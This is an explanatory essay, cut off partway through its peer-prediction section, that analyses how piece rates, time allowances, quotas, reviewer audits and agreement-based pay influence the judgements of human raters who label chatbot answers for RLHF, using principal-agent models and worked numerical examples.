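# How pay per task, speed targets and reviewer audits shape the judgements of AI raters

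## How AI raters are paid and how their work is checked

AI raters are paid to judge the output of AI models. They compare two answers from a chatbot, score an answer against a list of criteria or correct its mistakes, and the company that develops the model uses their judgements to train it further. Research papers often call them "annotators". Some are specialists, such as doctors or physicists, and many are freelancers who find the work through online platforms. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, list Scale AI, Surge AI and Prolific among the suppliers of such freelancers, and describe the freelancers' work as fast and cheap but variable in quality. They also distinguish mostly objective tasks, such as marking the cars in a photograph, from mostly subjective ones, such as deciding which of two chatbot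 answers is better, though both often go by the same name.

Employers can easily count and time a rater's finished tasks, but it is much harder for them to know how carefully the rater read. They therefore manage raters by the number of tasks finished, the time taken and how often the rater's answers match someone else's. Raters may then choose the answer they expect the checker to choose, whether or not they believe it is right.

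### One task, start to finish

A rater working from home through a platform might see a prompt, such as a request to explain a tax rule, with two answers below it. The rater reads both answers, checks as many facts as time permits, and picks one, sometimes with a sentence of explanation. A timer may be running. A reviewer may then agree or disagree with the choice. If the task passes, the platform credits the rater's account, and the choice goes into a training set. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a rater in India who analysed and compared two models' answers to the same prompt for Outlier, the division of Scale AI that recruits freelancers.

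*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents each entry in that training set as four items: the prompt, the two answers, and a preference label, which is 1 if the rater preferred the first answer and 0 if the rater preferred the second. The label does not record how long the rater thought or whether the rater believed the choice was right.

One common use of preference labels is to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, ties the scores to the labels. If r₁ is the score of answer 1 and r₂ the score of answer 2, the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 is

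P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

The predicted chance that a rater picks one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If raters pick longer answers more often than their content deserves, the reward model fits the choices better by scoring longer answers higher. Developers then train the AI model to produce answers that score well, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the AI model directly on the pairs. In both methods, the labels are the only information about the rater's judgement that training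 uses.

### Three ways to pay for the work

Under a piece rate, the company pays a fixed sum for each finished task, however long it took. Mindrift, a platform for freelance AI trainers, describes this arrangement in its terms. Two people on the same project receive the same amount per task, so someone who finishes ten tasks in an hour earns more than three times as much as someone who finishes three. Mindrift advertises an hourly figure, but uses it only to price the project. DataAnnotation also quotes an hourly rate but pays by the task. TELUS Digital's *Content Reviewer*, a job notice for search-engine rating, gives estimated hourly earnings, although the company pays by tasks completed.

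Under hourly pay with a time allowance, the company pays for time only up to a set number of minutes per task, which some employers call the average estimated time (AET). A rater who needs longer either works the extra minutes unpaid or submits before finishing the checks. If the company pays only for minutes worked, a rater gains nothing by finishing early, but if it pays the whole allowance to anyone who submits, the allowance is in effect a piece rate. One rater at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had the time per task reduced from 30 minutes to 15, according to a Guardian report reproduced in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (2025). A former Outlier worker alleges in a lawsuit that the company cut or denied pay for tasks that ran over the limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025).

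The remaining form is hourly pay with a quota, a required number of tasks per hour or day. A slow rater still gets paid for the hour but may lose the job. Platforms seldom advertise quotas, and DataAnnotation advertises that it has none. The closest thing to a public figure is for reviewers. Claru's *Data Quality Analyst* (2026), a job notice from a data vendor, tells applicants to expect 200 to 400 items on a typical day and to write a short justification for every rejection. Over a full eight hours, that would be one item every 72 to 144 seconds. Claru does not call the number a quota, but an applicant could reasonably read it as one.

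In *Improving Annotation Quality*, a dissertation that reviews the research on labelling work, Beck (2025) finds that neither pay per task nor pay per hour is better in theory. Pay per task encourages rushing, and pay per hour encourages taking needlessly long. Employers who pay by the hour can still push for speed by setting time allowances and quotas. Many companies use more than one form of pay. Outlier pays hourly or per task depending on the project, and Alignerr, another platform, also offers pay per turn of a conversation. Alignerr pays its reviewers by the hour even where it pays raters by the task, so a reviewer may have more paid time to think about a hurried answer than the rater who gave it.

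### Why companies check, and how

Companies have good reasons to check raters' work. Beck cites an experiment in which workers knowingly gave wrong answers when those paid better, but did so less when they sensed they might be caught. In another study, roughly twice as many people reported having an autistic child when a task was open only to such parents. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a messaging group of about 1,000 members where sellers offered false Outlier accounts. One seller claimed to receive ten ready-to-use accounts a day. Beck notes that members of a large forum for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk generally condemned cheating but tolerated reduced effort on badly paid tasks. Careful raters also have an interest in checks, because when pay is per task and nobody checks the work, the person who clicks at random earns the most.

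Checking a rater's choice between two letters of condolence is harder than checking the label on a photograph of a cat, because the letters usually have no answer key. Liu and colleagues start from the point that different raters may legitimately prefer different answers, so a label that differs from the reviewer's is not necessarily a mistake. Companies still need some standard, and three have become customary. Labelbox's guide for machine-learning teams, *How to Measure Quality when Training Machine Learning Models* (2019), already named all three as industry standard.

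- **Reviewer audit.** A second person checks a sample of the rater's work. Liu and colleagues regard this as the natural default in the industry. The reviewer often answers to somebody as well: Claru's *Annotation Audit Specialist*, another job notice, offers a bonus for the reviewer's own accuracy, which a third person audits on a random sample.
- **Gold item.** The company mixes in tasks whose answer it fixed beforehand. In Labelbox's *Benchmark* documentation, the first five items in a rater's queue are gold items and each later one has a 10% chance of being one. Some tools hide them: by default, according to Potato's *Quality Control* manual, the software records the result for administrators and gives the rater no feedback. Eckman and colleagues recommend that raters pass a set of gold items before they start at all.
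- **Agreement with other raters.** Several people label the same task and the company compares their answers. Labelbox's *Quality analysis* documentation uses the name consensus scoring for this.

For preference tasks, these checks are less separate than they look. Labelbox advises customers who lack a correct answer to create one by taking the consensus choice and having highly trusted people verify it. A gold item made this way is an earlier group's opinion, which the company treats as fact. Consensus labels can also hide disagreement. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* points out that two items can have the same most common label even though raters were nearly unanimous on one and split on the other.

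Each of these checks produces a quality score, the share of a rater's checked answers that match the reviewer, the gold item or the other raters. In a simple model by Liu and colleagues, a careful rater's label is a random draw from the opinions of the whole population, and a careless rater flips a coin. If 90% of people would prefer answer 1, and the reviewer would choose it with the same probability, a careful rater matches the reviewer 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If opinion splits 60 to 40, the careful rater matches only 52% of the time. The careless rater matches 50% of the time in both cases, so on close calls it is hard to distinguish the two with an audit.

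Liu and colleagues then calculated how many audited labels a company would need to distinguish fully careful raters from partly careless ones. In three of four preference datasets, it would need between 100 and 500 per rater, even under assumptions that favour the auditor. It would need far fewer in the fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, the company would have to check several hundred of them every week, and a company that could afford that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling instead. Liu and colleagues propose showing raters some tasks twice to see whether they give the same answer both times.

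The same arithmetic shows why a rater might try to predict the reviewer. A rater who knew which way the reviewer leaned, and always answered that way, would match 90% of the time on the clear case and 60% on the close one, beating the careful and honest rater on both. Real raters may not know the reviewer's leanings well enough to do this, but any who did could raise their scores.

### What a low score costs

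The mildest penalty is losing pay for a task. Mindrift does not pay for work that fails its quality check, although some projects allow a second attempt. It also does not pay for tasks that expire before the rater submits them. On some Alignerr projects, a task can complete the review cycle and still go unpaid because it did not receive the separate status "Accepted".

A low score can also mean a lower rate. DataAnnotation says its rates "scale with complexity and performance", and TELUS Digital warns that earnings may vary with quality and productivity. The most serious penalty is losing the work altogether. Annotation Hub, an onboarding guide for raters, describes a platform where poor work leads to fewer tasks, then to removal from projects, and eventually to removal from the platform. This is one guide from an unnamed company, so it is not evidence of how common the practice is. Where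 raters can lose work this way, a rejected task wastes minutes of their time, but a falling score puts all their later income from the platform at risk. A rater who thinks ahead will therefore care more about the reviewer's opinion than the pay for a single task would suggest.

### The claim, link by link

The claim that these arrangements damage the data is really a chain of four claims:

1. The incentive (the piece rate, the allowance, the quota or the audit) changes how much effort the rater puts into judging.
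2. A rater who puts in less effort falls back on either guessing or predicting the reviewer.
3. The resulting labels contain errors that careful judgement would have avoided.
4. The model that trains on those labels inherits the errors.

Raters who guess add random error, which favours each answer equally often. If raters flip a coin on a fifth of tasks, an answer that 90% of people would prefer gets 82% of the labels. The reward model still ranks that answer higher, but by a smaller margin (in the Bradley-Terry formula the gap shrinks from about 2.2 points to 1.5). Raters who try to predict the reviewer's choice can add systematic error, which favours the same kind of answer each time. A rater who believes that reviewers like long, confident answers may choose by these surface cues, which are visible at a glance and often, but not always, go with a better answer. Enough of these labels can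 make the reward model rank the worse answer higher, and collecting more of them does not help.

A rater who tries to predict the reviewer's judgement may be diligent, studying the reviewer's notes closely in order to keep their account. If the reviewer applies the developer's guidelines well, a rater who predicts the reviewer accurately delivers what the developer asked for. The harm to the labels depends on how far the reviewer's judgement departs from a careful one.

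No single kind of evidence shows how pay and checks affect raters' judgements and, through them, the trained model. Economic theory can be used to predict how much effort a self-interested rater would make under a given contract, and whether they would guess or predict the reviewer's answer, but not how many raters behave that way. Payment experiments can measure effort and errors directly, most cleanly on tasks with a known answer, which preference tasks tend to lack. Raters' own accounts are the best source on whether people deliberately try to match the reviewer, but a poor one on how many labels change as a result. Company documents can establish which checks exist and how often raters agree, but a high agreement rate does not show whether the raters judged carefully or all predicted the same reviewer's answer. Training experiments test whether a model inherits label errors, but when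 researchers plant those errors themselves, the results cannot show how often working raters make them.

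## What economic theory predicts a rater will do

Economists study situations like the rater's with principal-agent models. The principal (here the company) offers a contract but cannot see how hard the agent (here the rater) works. The agent does whatever pays best under the contract. A small model of this kind, with invented numbers, shows when careful work pays.

### A worked example

Suppose a task pays $5 and asks which of two chatbot answers is better. The rater can go by a surface cue, such as length, which takes 5 minutes, or check the facts, which takes 15. Both methods lead to the same choice on 80% of pairs. On the other 20% they conflict and checking the facts gives the right choice, but the rater cannot tell in advance which pairs those are. A rater who always picks the longer answer therefore mislabels one pair in five, and these errors are systematic because they all favour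 longer answers.

The reviewer has the same two methods. With probability q the reviewer checks the facts, and otherwise goes by the cue. A rater fails an audit only when the cue and the facts conflict and the reviewer used the other method:

- A rater who goes by the cue fails 0.2 × q of audited tasks.
- A rater who checks the facts fails 0.2 × (1 − q) of them.

Suppose the reviewer is usually in a hurry and checks the facts only 30% of the time. The careful rater then passes 86% of audits and the cue-follower 94%, even though the careful rater spends three times as long on each task. If the company drops everyone who passes fewer than 90%, it will tend to keep the cue-followers and lose the careful raters. This would happen even if no rater thought about incentives, because some people follow the cue out of habit and they would make up a growing share of the workforce.

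The two failure rates are equal when q is 0.5. When q is lower, careful work fails the audit more often than careless work. A low q is plausible, because a reviewer who handles hundreds of items a day, as in the Claru job notice, cannot spend 15 minutes on most of them.

Liu and colleagues have a more general formula for how care affects the score. If a rater judges a share η of tasks carefully and flips a coin on the rest, the chance of matching the reviewer is

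(1 + cη) / 2, where c = 4 × (p − ½) × (pₑ − ½)

Here p is the share of people who prefer answer 1, and pₑ is the chance that the reviewer prefers it. Care raises the score when the reviewer is likely to choose the answer most people prefer (c is positive) and lowers it when the reviewer is likely to choose the other answer (c is negative). If 80% of people prefer answer 1 but the reviewer would choose it only 30% of the time, a fully careful rater matches the reviewer 38% of the time, which is worse than flipping a coin. Liu and colleagues think a rater and a reviewer are unlikely to disagree on most samples.

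In the worked example, the careful rater still matches the hurried reviewer on 86% of tasks, far more than a coin-flipper would, but the cue-follower matches on 94%. Liu and colleagues' model has no cue-followers, because its careless raters only guess. The check they propose, showing raters some tasks twice, would expose people who guess, but someone who always picks the longer answer would pick it both times and pass.

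### How large a penalty makes care pay

Now take a good reviewer, who checks the facts 90% of the time. The cue-follower fails 18% of audits and the careful rater 2%. If the company audits 5% of tasks, the chance of a failed audit on any one task is 0.9% for the cue-follower and 0.1% for the careful rater. Let F be everything a failed audit costs the rater, in dollars, and suppose there is always another task waiting. Average income per minute is then

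- going by the cue: (5 − 0.009F) / 5
- checking the facts: (5 − 0.001F) / 15

Checking the facts pays better when

(5 − 0.001F) / 15 > (5 − 0.009F) / 5

Multiplying both sides by 15 gives

5 − 0.001F > 15 − 0.027F

0.026F > 10

F > 384.6

A failed audit has to cost the rater about $385, or the pay for 77 tasks, before careful work pays better than following cues. Before any penalties, the cue-follower finishes 12 tasks an hour and earns $60, while the careful rater finishes four and earns $20. The cue-follower fails an audit only about once in nine hours of work, and the careful rater about once in 250, so each failure has to cost a lot to offset the $40 an hour difference.

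Refusing to pay for rejected tasks falls far short of this. Even if the company audited every task and withheld the $5 for each failure, the cue-follower would earn $49.20 an hour and the careful rater $19.60.

The required penalty also depends on the reviewer. With 5% of tasks audited, it comes out as follows:

| How often the reviewer checks the facts | Audits the cue-follower fails | Audits the careful rater fails | Penalty above which care pays |
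|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0% | $333 |
| 90% | 18% | 2% | $385 |
| 70% | 14% | 6% | $556 |
| 60% | 12% | 8% | $714 |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | none is enough |
| 30% | 6% | 14% | none is enough |

Doubling the share of audited tasks halves the penalty needed in each of the top four rows. In the bottom two rows, no penalty would make careful work the better choice, because a careful rater fails at least as many audits per task as a fast one and takes three times as long over each task.

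If the platform offers only a few tasks a day, a fast rater soon runs out, and the minutes saved are worth only what the rater can do with them elsewhere. For someone who values that time at $12 an hour, the extra ten minutes of checking cost $2. With the 90% reviewer, checking lowers the chance of a failed audit by 0.8 percentage points per task, so a penalty of $250 would be enough to offset that cost.

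Few penalties run to hundreds of dollars. The most obvious is losing the account and all future income from the platform. The size of that loss depends on what else the rater could earn. If a careful rater earns $20 an hour, works 20 hours a week and could earn $15 an hour elsewhere, the account is worth $100 a week more than the next-best job. A failed audit would have to cost the rater $385, or nearly four weeks of that difference. If the company closes an account after only one failed audit in ten, the account has to be worth $3,850, or more than 38 weeks of the difference. A rater who expects the project to end next month has much less to lose.

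*Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, a textbook chapter by Rasmusen (2005), describes one way to secure effort that an employer cannot see, which is to pay high "efficiency wages". A worker who earns more than they could elsewhere has a reason to avoid dismissal. Platforms can also give workers more to lose without paying them more cash. *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments*, a theoretical paper on non-monetary rewards, gives the example of gig platforms that offer good workers better matches. For a rater, that might mean first access to well-paid projects.

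In Liu and colleagues' model of contracts, the company does worse than it would if it could see quality directly, but the shortfall shrinks as it audits more tasks. If pay has only two levels, such as a bonus or no bonus, quadrupling the audits cuts the shortfall to a little under half. If pay rises smoothly with the quality score, quadrupling them cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. Closing an account is also all-or-nothing, so by this reasoning it makes poor use of the information in an audit.

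A larger threat also gives raters a stronger incentive to do what the reviewer rewards, which is to follow the facts with the 90% reviewer and the cue with the 30% reviewer.

### The same choice under hourly pay

If the company instead pays $20 an hour with no quota, both raters earn the same, so going by the cue brings in no extra money. It still leads to more failed audits with the 90% reviewer, so any penalty makes careful rating the better choice. This is the best theoretical argument for hourly pay.

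Under hourly pay, a rater can still go by the cue and then do nothing for ten minutes, and some will if checking is tiring. Suppose a rater would give up 50 cents per task to avoid the effort of checking. Checking lowers the chance of failure by 0.8 percentage points per task, so the penalty must exceed $62.50 (0.50 / 0.008) to make checking worthwhile. That is about a sixth of the figure under the piece rate. Hourly pay doesn't correct for a hurried reviewer, however. With the 30% reviewer, a rater who follows the cue and idles still gets a better quality score than the careful rater, for less work.

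Companies can limit idling with a quota, but a quota brings back the pressure to work fast. A rater who has to finish six tasks an hour has time to check the facts on three and must go by the cue on the others, so they mislabel 10% of the pairs. At 12 tasks an hour there is no time to check anything. A time allowance has a similar effect. If the company pays for only 10 minutes per task, a rater who takes 15 earns $13.33 an hour instead of $20.

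### When only one duty is measured

In the example, the rater must be both fast and careful, and the company measures speed much better than care. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how this affects the best contract. They give the example of a school that pays teachers by their pupils' scores on tests of basic skills. The teachers may then spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

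Their simplest version of the argument makes these assumptions:

- The worker divides effort between a measured duty and an unmeasured one. The personal cost depends only on total effort, so more time on one duty makes time on the other more costly.
- People like working up to a point, and need extra pay only to go beyond it.
- Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus rate multiplied by the measured result.
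- Without the unmeasured duty, the work is worthless to the employer.

A piece rate pays a rater for the number of tasks finished but not for checking facts, which the employer doesn't measure. Any positive rate makes each minute of checking cost the rater money, so the rater puts all their effort into speed and the employer gets nothing of value. At a rate of zero, the rater still does as much work as they enjoy. They have no reason to prefer one duty to the other, so they are willing to divide their time as the employer asks, and the employer gets something useful. A negative rate would make the rater neglect finishing tasks and work less overall. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage. This holds even for workers who do not mind risk, whereas earlier theory explained weak incentives mainly by workers' dislike of risky pay.

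The last assumption is too strong for raters. A cue-follower's labels are right 80% of the time, so they are not worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for less extreme cases. Leaving risk aside, the best bonus rate is

bonus rate = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ is what an extra unit of the measured duty is worth to the employer and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured duty. The fraction is the amount of the unmeasured duty that the worker gives up for each extra unit of the measured one. If an extra unit of speed is worth $10 to the company, an extra unit of care is worth $8, and each unit of speed displaces half a unit of care, the best bonus rate is $6. If a unit of care is worth $20, the best rate is zero. The formula assumes that the worker would provide some care without extra pay, so a piece rate does more harm where raters are conscientious to begin with.

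One remedy is to measure quality better. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who use piece rates often monitor quality closely too. Another is to split the job, giving one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest, with weak ones. A company could pay by the task for labels that have a definite answer and by the hour for judgements of quality. It could not split a single comparison, because the person who reads the two answers also decides how fast to read them. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge this limit for piece rates in general.

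Their account of contractors is also relevant, because many raters are freelancers. They compare fast-food franchisees, who keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, with the managers of company-owned restaurants, who typically get no bonus. Strong incentives suit franchisees because they own the business and lose money if they let it run down. A freelance rater paid per task has a contractor's strong incentive to produce, but the company owns the labels, and the rater loses nothing from an undetected mistake. In this respect the rater is more like the restaurant manager, who, under the theory, should get a fixed wage.

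Companies can also use the theory to defend piece rates. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect people who work from home, as many raters do, to have stronger performance pay, because an employer cannot easily stop them from doing other things during working hours. A fixed wage would protect careful work, but the company would be paying for hours it cannot monitor.

### Reporting what the boss thinks

Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument explains why a worker would neglect a duty that nobody measures. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, looked at workers whose output a supervisor does judge, but only by opinion. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a blog post about the article, sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

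1. A boss needs to estimate something, such as the best setting for a machine. A worker can investigate, and the harder they work, the more accurate their estimate.
2. The boss also has an estimate, but a rougher one. Nobody will ever learn the true value.
3. The boss cannot see how hard the worker tried, and has nothing to compare the worker's estimate with except their own. Pay therefore depends on how close the two estimates are.
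4. If the worker has no idea what the boss thinks, this works well. Both estimates follow the truth, so the best way to come close to the boss is to find out the truth.
5. If the worker can find out what the boss thinks, it pays to spend effort on that instead, and to shift the report towards it.

Suppose the worker's research points to a setting of 80, but a colleague mentions that the boss has about 60 in mind. If pay falls by $1 for every point between the worker's report and the boss's estimate, honestly reporting 80 costs the worker about $20, while reporting 60 costs almost nothing. The boss then takes the report of 60 as confirmation, so the research they paid for has no effect.

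Prendergast concludes that workers want to conform because of the incentive scheme the firm uses to make them try. A firm may therefore do better without incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honest reports. Conformity is inefficient even when workers do not mind risk, and it makes firms more likely to centralise decisions.

The argument applies fairly directly to raters, because the reviewer's opinion is often used in place of an answer key, and raters can learn that opinion from rejected tasks and written comments. In the worked example, a rater who knows that the reviewer usually judges by length can usually match the reviewer without reading either answer closely.

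In the model, a boss who wants honest reports should keep quiet about their own opinion. According to the Overcoming Bias post, however, real bosses of yes men usually make their opinions clear, possibly because they have bosses too. A manager who disagrees with all their subordinates looks incompetent, so the manager benefits when the subordinates know what to say. Similarly, where a third person audits the reviewer, as at Claru, frequent disputes with raters could make the reviewer look bad. *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel's study of biased supervisors, also warns that monitoring supervisors' decisions directly can create yes men. Another layer of audits may therefore spread the problem upwards.

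Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) dispute Prendergast's conclusion in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showing that a well-designed contract can get both full effort and honest reports from the worker. If they are right, the problem comes from simple rules that pay workers for reports close to the boss's own view, and firms need not give up incentive pay to keep workers honest. The next section covers a separate attempt at the same goal, schemes that pay raters for agreeing with one another.

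Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that the market solves the problem of yes men, because firms that rely on them lose money and tend to go bankrupt. He sees yes men as mainly a problem for governments. His argument requires someone to notice the loss and trace it to its cause, which is hard with preference labels. Liu and colleagues point out that developers pool the labels of many raters, often add AI-generated data, and see the effect on the trained model only later and with a lot of noise. This makes it nearly impossible to trace a disappointing model back to one rater's labels.

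### If the reviewer is careful and expert

The main reply is that predicting the reviewer's verdict is harmless when the reviewer is good. If the reviewer always checks the facts, a rater can match every verdict only by getting the facts right. On questions of style or policy, an experienced reviewer is probably the best judge of what the company's guidelines mean.

Deferring can also be sensible for a rater. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu explain that a superior's instruction contains information, so a reasonable person gives it weight even when their own evidence points the other way. If a doctor corrects a rater's judgement about a drug dose and the rater applies the correction to later tasks, the rater has learned something and the labels improve.

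When a reviewer checks the facts more than half the time, the facts are the best guide to the reviewer's verdict, so the right answer is the safest one for the rater. But a rater on a piece rate can still earn more by answering quickly from the cue. If the reviewer checks the facts 90% of the time, a rater who spends five minutes with the cue will match 82% of verdicts. Another ten minutes of checking raises that to 98%, but the extra checking is worth doing only if a failed audit costs the rater more than $385.

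The reply also assumes that the reviewer knows at least as much as the rater. That is often true when a company hires many freelancers for simple comparisons and has an experienced person check a few. It is less likely when the rater is a physicist and the reviewer is a generalist. Prendergast's model fits the physicist's case, because its boss hires the worker to find out what the boss does not know. A company that pays extra for expert raters therefore has more to lose from a reviewer who cannot follow their work. Liu and colleagues note that a company relying on experts to check raters must also find a way to check the experts.

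### What the model leaves out

**What raters believe about the reviewer.** The worked example assumes that raters know how often the reviewer checks the facts. In practice they would have to infer this from their results, and with 5% of tasks audited, a careful rater needs 250 hours of work to collect 50 verdicts. Most will instead rely on rejection notes, guidelines and what other raters tell them. A rater who wrongly thinks the reviewer skims has the same reason to follow the cue as one who is right.

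**Pride.** Many people want to do a job well for its own sake. *Shirking and Motivations in Firms* (Minkler, 2002) reports a national survey in which 82.7% of respondents said they would very likely keep an agreement to work hard even if their employer could hardly monitor them. On average they ranked moral reasons first, then enjoyment of the work, pressure from colleagues and, last, positive incentives. People tend to describe themselves generously in surveys, and a freelancer on a platform may not feel they have made such an agreement. Still, the answers suggest that treating raters as purely self-interested is a simplification.

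In the worked example, a rater paid per task with no penalties would choose care only if they valued doing the task properly at more than $10, twice the pay for the task. Under hourly pay without a quota, they would choose care if their satisfaction from doing the task properly outweighed the effort of checking. The way a company pays therefore determines how much a conscientious rater has to give up to work carefully.

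**Social norms.** Sliwka (2007) modelled workers who behave fairly only if they believe that enough other people do. Such workers might read strict audits as a sign that their colleagues cheat, and start to cut corners themselves. The worked example cannot show this effect, because it assumes that a bigger penalty affects only the rater's income.

Kim and Ryu also describe a reason to disagree with a superior. When only the worker knows how good their information is, defying an instruction can show confidence and ability. A rater in a small expert team might earn respect by contesting a bad review. A freelancer who never meets the reviewer has little chance of that, so reputation probably does less to protect honest disagreement on large platforms.

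Liu and colleagues mention exhaustion as a common cause of poor labels, even among well-meaning raters. If a tired rater needs 25 minutes for a check that took 15 in the morning, and using the cue still takes 5, the penalty needed to make the careful check worthwhile rises from $385 to about $455. Tired raters may also get the facts wrong after checking them, and no penalty would prevent that.

In *The Provision of Incentives in Firms*, a survey of existing research, Prendergast (1999) found considerable evidence that people respond to performance pay, but less evidence that firms design contracts as the theory predicts. He also found that economists still knew little about how firms motivate workers whose output is hard to measure, and raters who compare chatbot answers are workers of that kind.

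## When paying for agreement rewards honest answers

A company with no answer key and no reviewer it trusts can still pay raters for matching one another, which researchers call output agreement. The best-known case is the ESP Game, in which two strangers see the same picture and score points when both type the same word. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) reports that the game collected labels for more than 100 million images. Consensus scoring becomes a form of output agreement when a rater's pay or place on a project depends on the score.

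### A rater who knows more than the others

Take a tax specialist who compares a long, polished answer with a short, plain one, and notices that the long answer relies on a repealed rule. Suppose that:

- 30% of long answers contain a hidden error of this kind, which makes the short answer better.
- Ordinary raters pick the short answer 30% of the time when the long one has such an error and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Overall they pick it for 16% of pairs.
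- The specialist is 95% sure of the error.

The chance that an ordinary rater picks the short answer is then 29% (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.1). If the company pays $1 for a match, the specialist earns 29 cents on average for an honest label and 71 cents for choosing the answer they believe is worse.

*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) gives the condition under which honesty pays when there are two possible answers. Whichever answer a rater favours, the rater they are compared with must be more likely than not to favour it too. Raters with similar knowledge often meet this condition, but specialists and people with unusual tastes don't. If 70% of people prefer one of two condolence letters, a rater who honestly prefers the other will match only 30% of the time.

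Raters can also ignore the answers altogether. If they all agree to click the first answer every time, they all earn the maximum payment.

### What output agreement collects

Waggoner and Chen concluded that output agreement gives a company the players' common knowledge rather than their honest opinions. Common knowledge means facts that all the players know, that all know the others know, and so on. For example, someone who recognises a woodcock in a picture may type "bird" because the other player may not know the species.

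They prove that giving the best answer based on common knowledge is a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who changes their answer alone loses money. This holds for any question and any pattern of knowledge among the players. In an earlier version, *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (2013), they present this result as the reason output agreement is useful even though it can't guarantee truthful answers.

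Players who reason about each other may not even get as far as common knowledge. One of Waggoner and Chen's examples works like this when put in terms of two raters, Ana and Ben:

1. In 40% of pairs the long answer is better. In 35% the short answer is better because the long one has an error that Ben misses, and in 25% because it has an error that Ben notices.
2. Ana spots every error but can't tell which ones Ben notices. They both know all of this about each other.
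3. When Ben sees no error, the long answer is slightly more likely to be the better one (53%), so he honestly picks it.
4. When Ana sees an error, there is a 58% chance that Ben missed it and will pick the long answer. She therefore picks the long answer too, and so ends up picking it every time.
5. Ben can work this out, so he also picks the long answer every time, even when he has seen the error.

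Both raters now choose the long answer for every pair, although the short one is better in 60% of them. In a quarter of pairs, both know they are choosing the worse answer. Waggoner and Chen show that the example can be changed so that the raters still always pick the long answer even though the short one is almost always better.

If players report a number and lose money according to the squared distance between their reports, this kind of reasoning leads them to the average implied by common knowledge. Waggoner and Chen prove that there is no such guarantee when players report the most likely of several options, which is close to what a rater does when picking the better of two answers. A company that asked for scores out of seven might therefore avoid Ana and Ben's problem, but the scores would still leave out whatever only one rater knew.

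Raters judging the same answer probably all notice its length and layout, and all know the company's published guidelines. A rater can be confident that another rater noticed the bullet points, but not that they found the mistake in the fourth paragraph. If so, paying for agreement rewards raters for using surface cues, even if none of them is lazy.

Waggoner and Chen also prove that no scheme can guarantee anything better than common knowledge unless it verifies answers or assumes something about what raters know. Suppose one rater is an expert and the others see nothing that depends on which answer is better. The others' reports will be the same either way, so payments based on them can't give the expert a strict reason to change their answer when the truth changes.

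### Paying for more than agreement

Researchers have therefore tried to make honest answers pay by adding assumptions. Three schemes have been especially influential.

**The Bayesian truth serum.** Prelec proposed this in 2004. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of the other raters will give each answer. The payment rule is

score = log(x / y) + α × Σ xₖ log(pₖ / xₖ)

Here x is the share of raters who gave the same answer as this rater, and y is the geometric mean of the shares that raters predicted for it. The second part rewards accurate predictions. In it, xₖ is the share who gave answer k, pₖ is this rater's prediction of that share, and α sets how much predictions count.

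The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. A rater's own opinion is some evidence of what others think, so people who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. The tax specialist expects 29% of raters to pick the short answer. If the average prediction is 16%, the specialist expects a score of about 0.59 for choosing the short answer and −0.17 for choosing the long one, so the minority view now pays better.

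This reasoning requires raters to start from the same beliefs and to draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. It also requires a very large group. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, object that the guarantee holds only if the number of raters per task grows without limit, and each rater adds to the cost. A company that sends each pair to three people can't rely on this guarantee. A rater paid per task would also have to make the predictions in the same few minutes as the judgement.

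The scheme also has uninformative equilibria, in which raters' answers reveal nothing about the task. For example, if everyone picks the long answer and predicts that everyone else will too, the actual and predicted shares are equal and everyone scores zero. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that honesty is still the best-paid equilibrium in Prelec's scheme. A later version by Witkowski and Parkes works with small groups, but honesty is no longer the best-paid equilibrium because raters who all give the same answer earn the maximum.

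In **peer prediction**, a scheme Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, the company turns each rater's report into a forecast of what another rater will say and pays the rater according to the forecast's accuracy. It scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster earns most on average by giving their true probabilities.

Suppose the company pays the specialist $1 minus the squared gap between its forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the other rater picks the short answer and 0 if not. The company knows that the other rater will pick the short answer 29% of the time when the specialist prefers it, and about 10% of the time when the specialist prefers the long one. If the specialist has seen the error and says so, the company forecasts 29% and the specialist earns 79.4 cents on average. Hiding the error lowers the forecast to 10% and the specialist's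 average pay to 75.8 cents.

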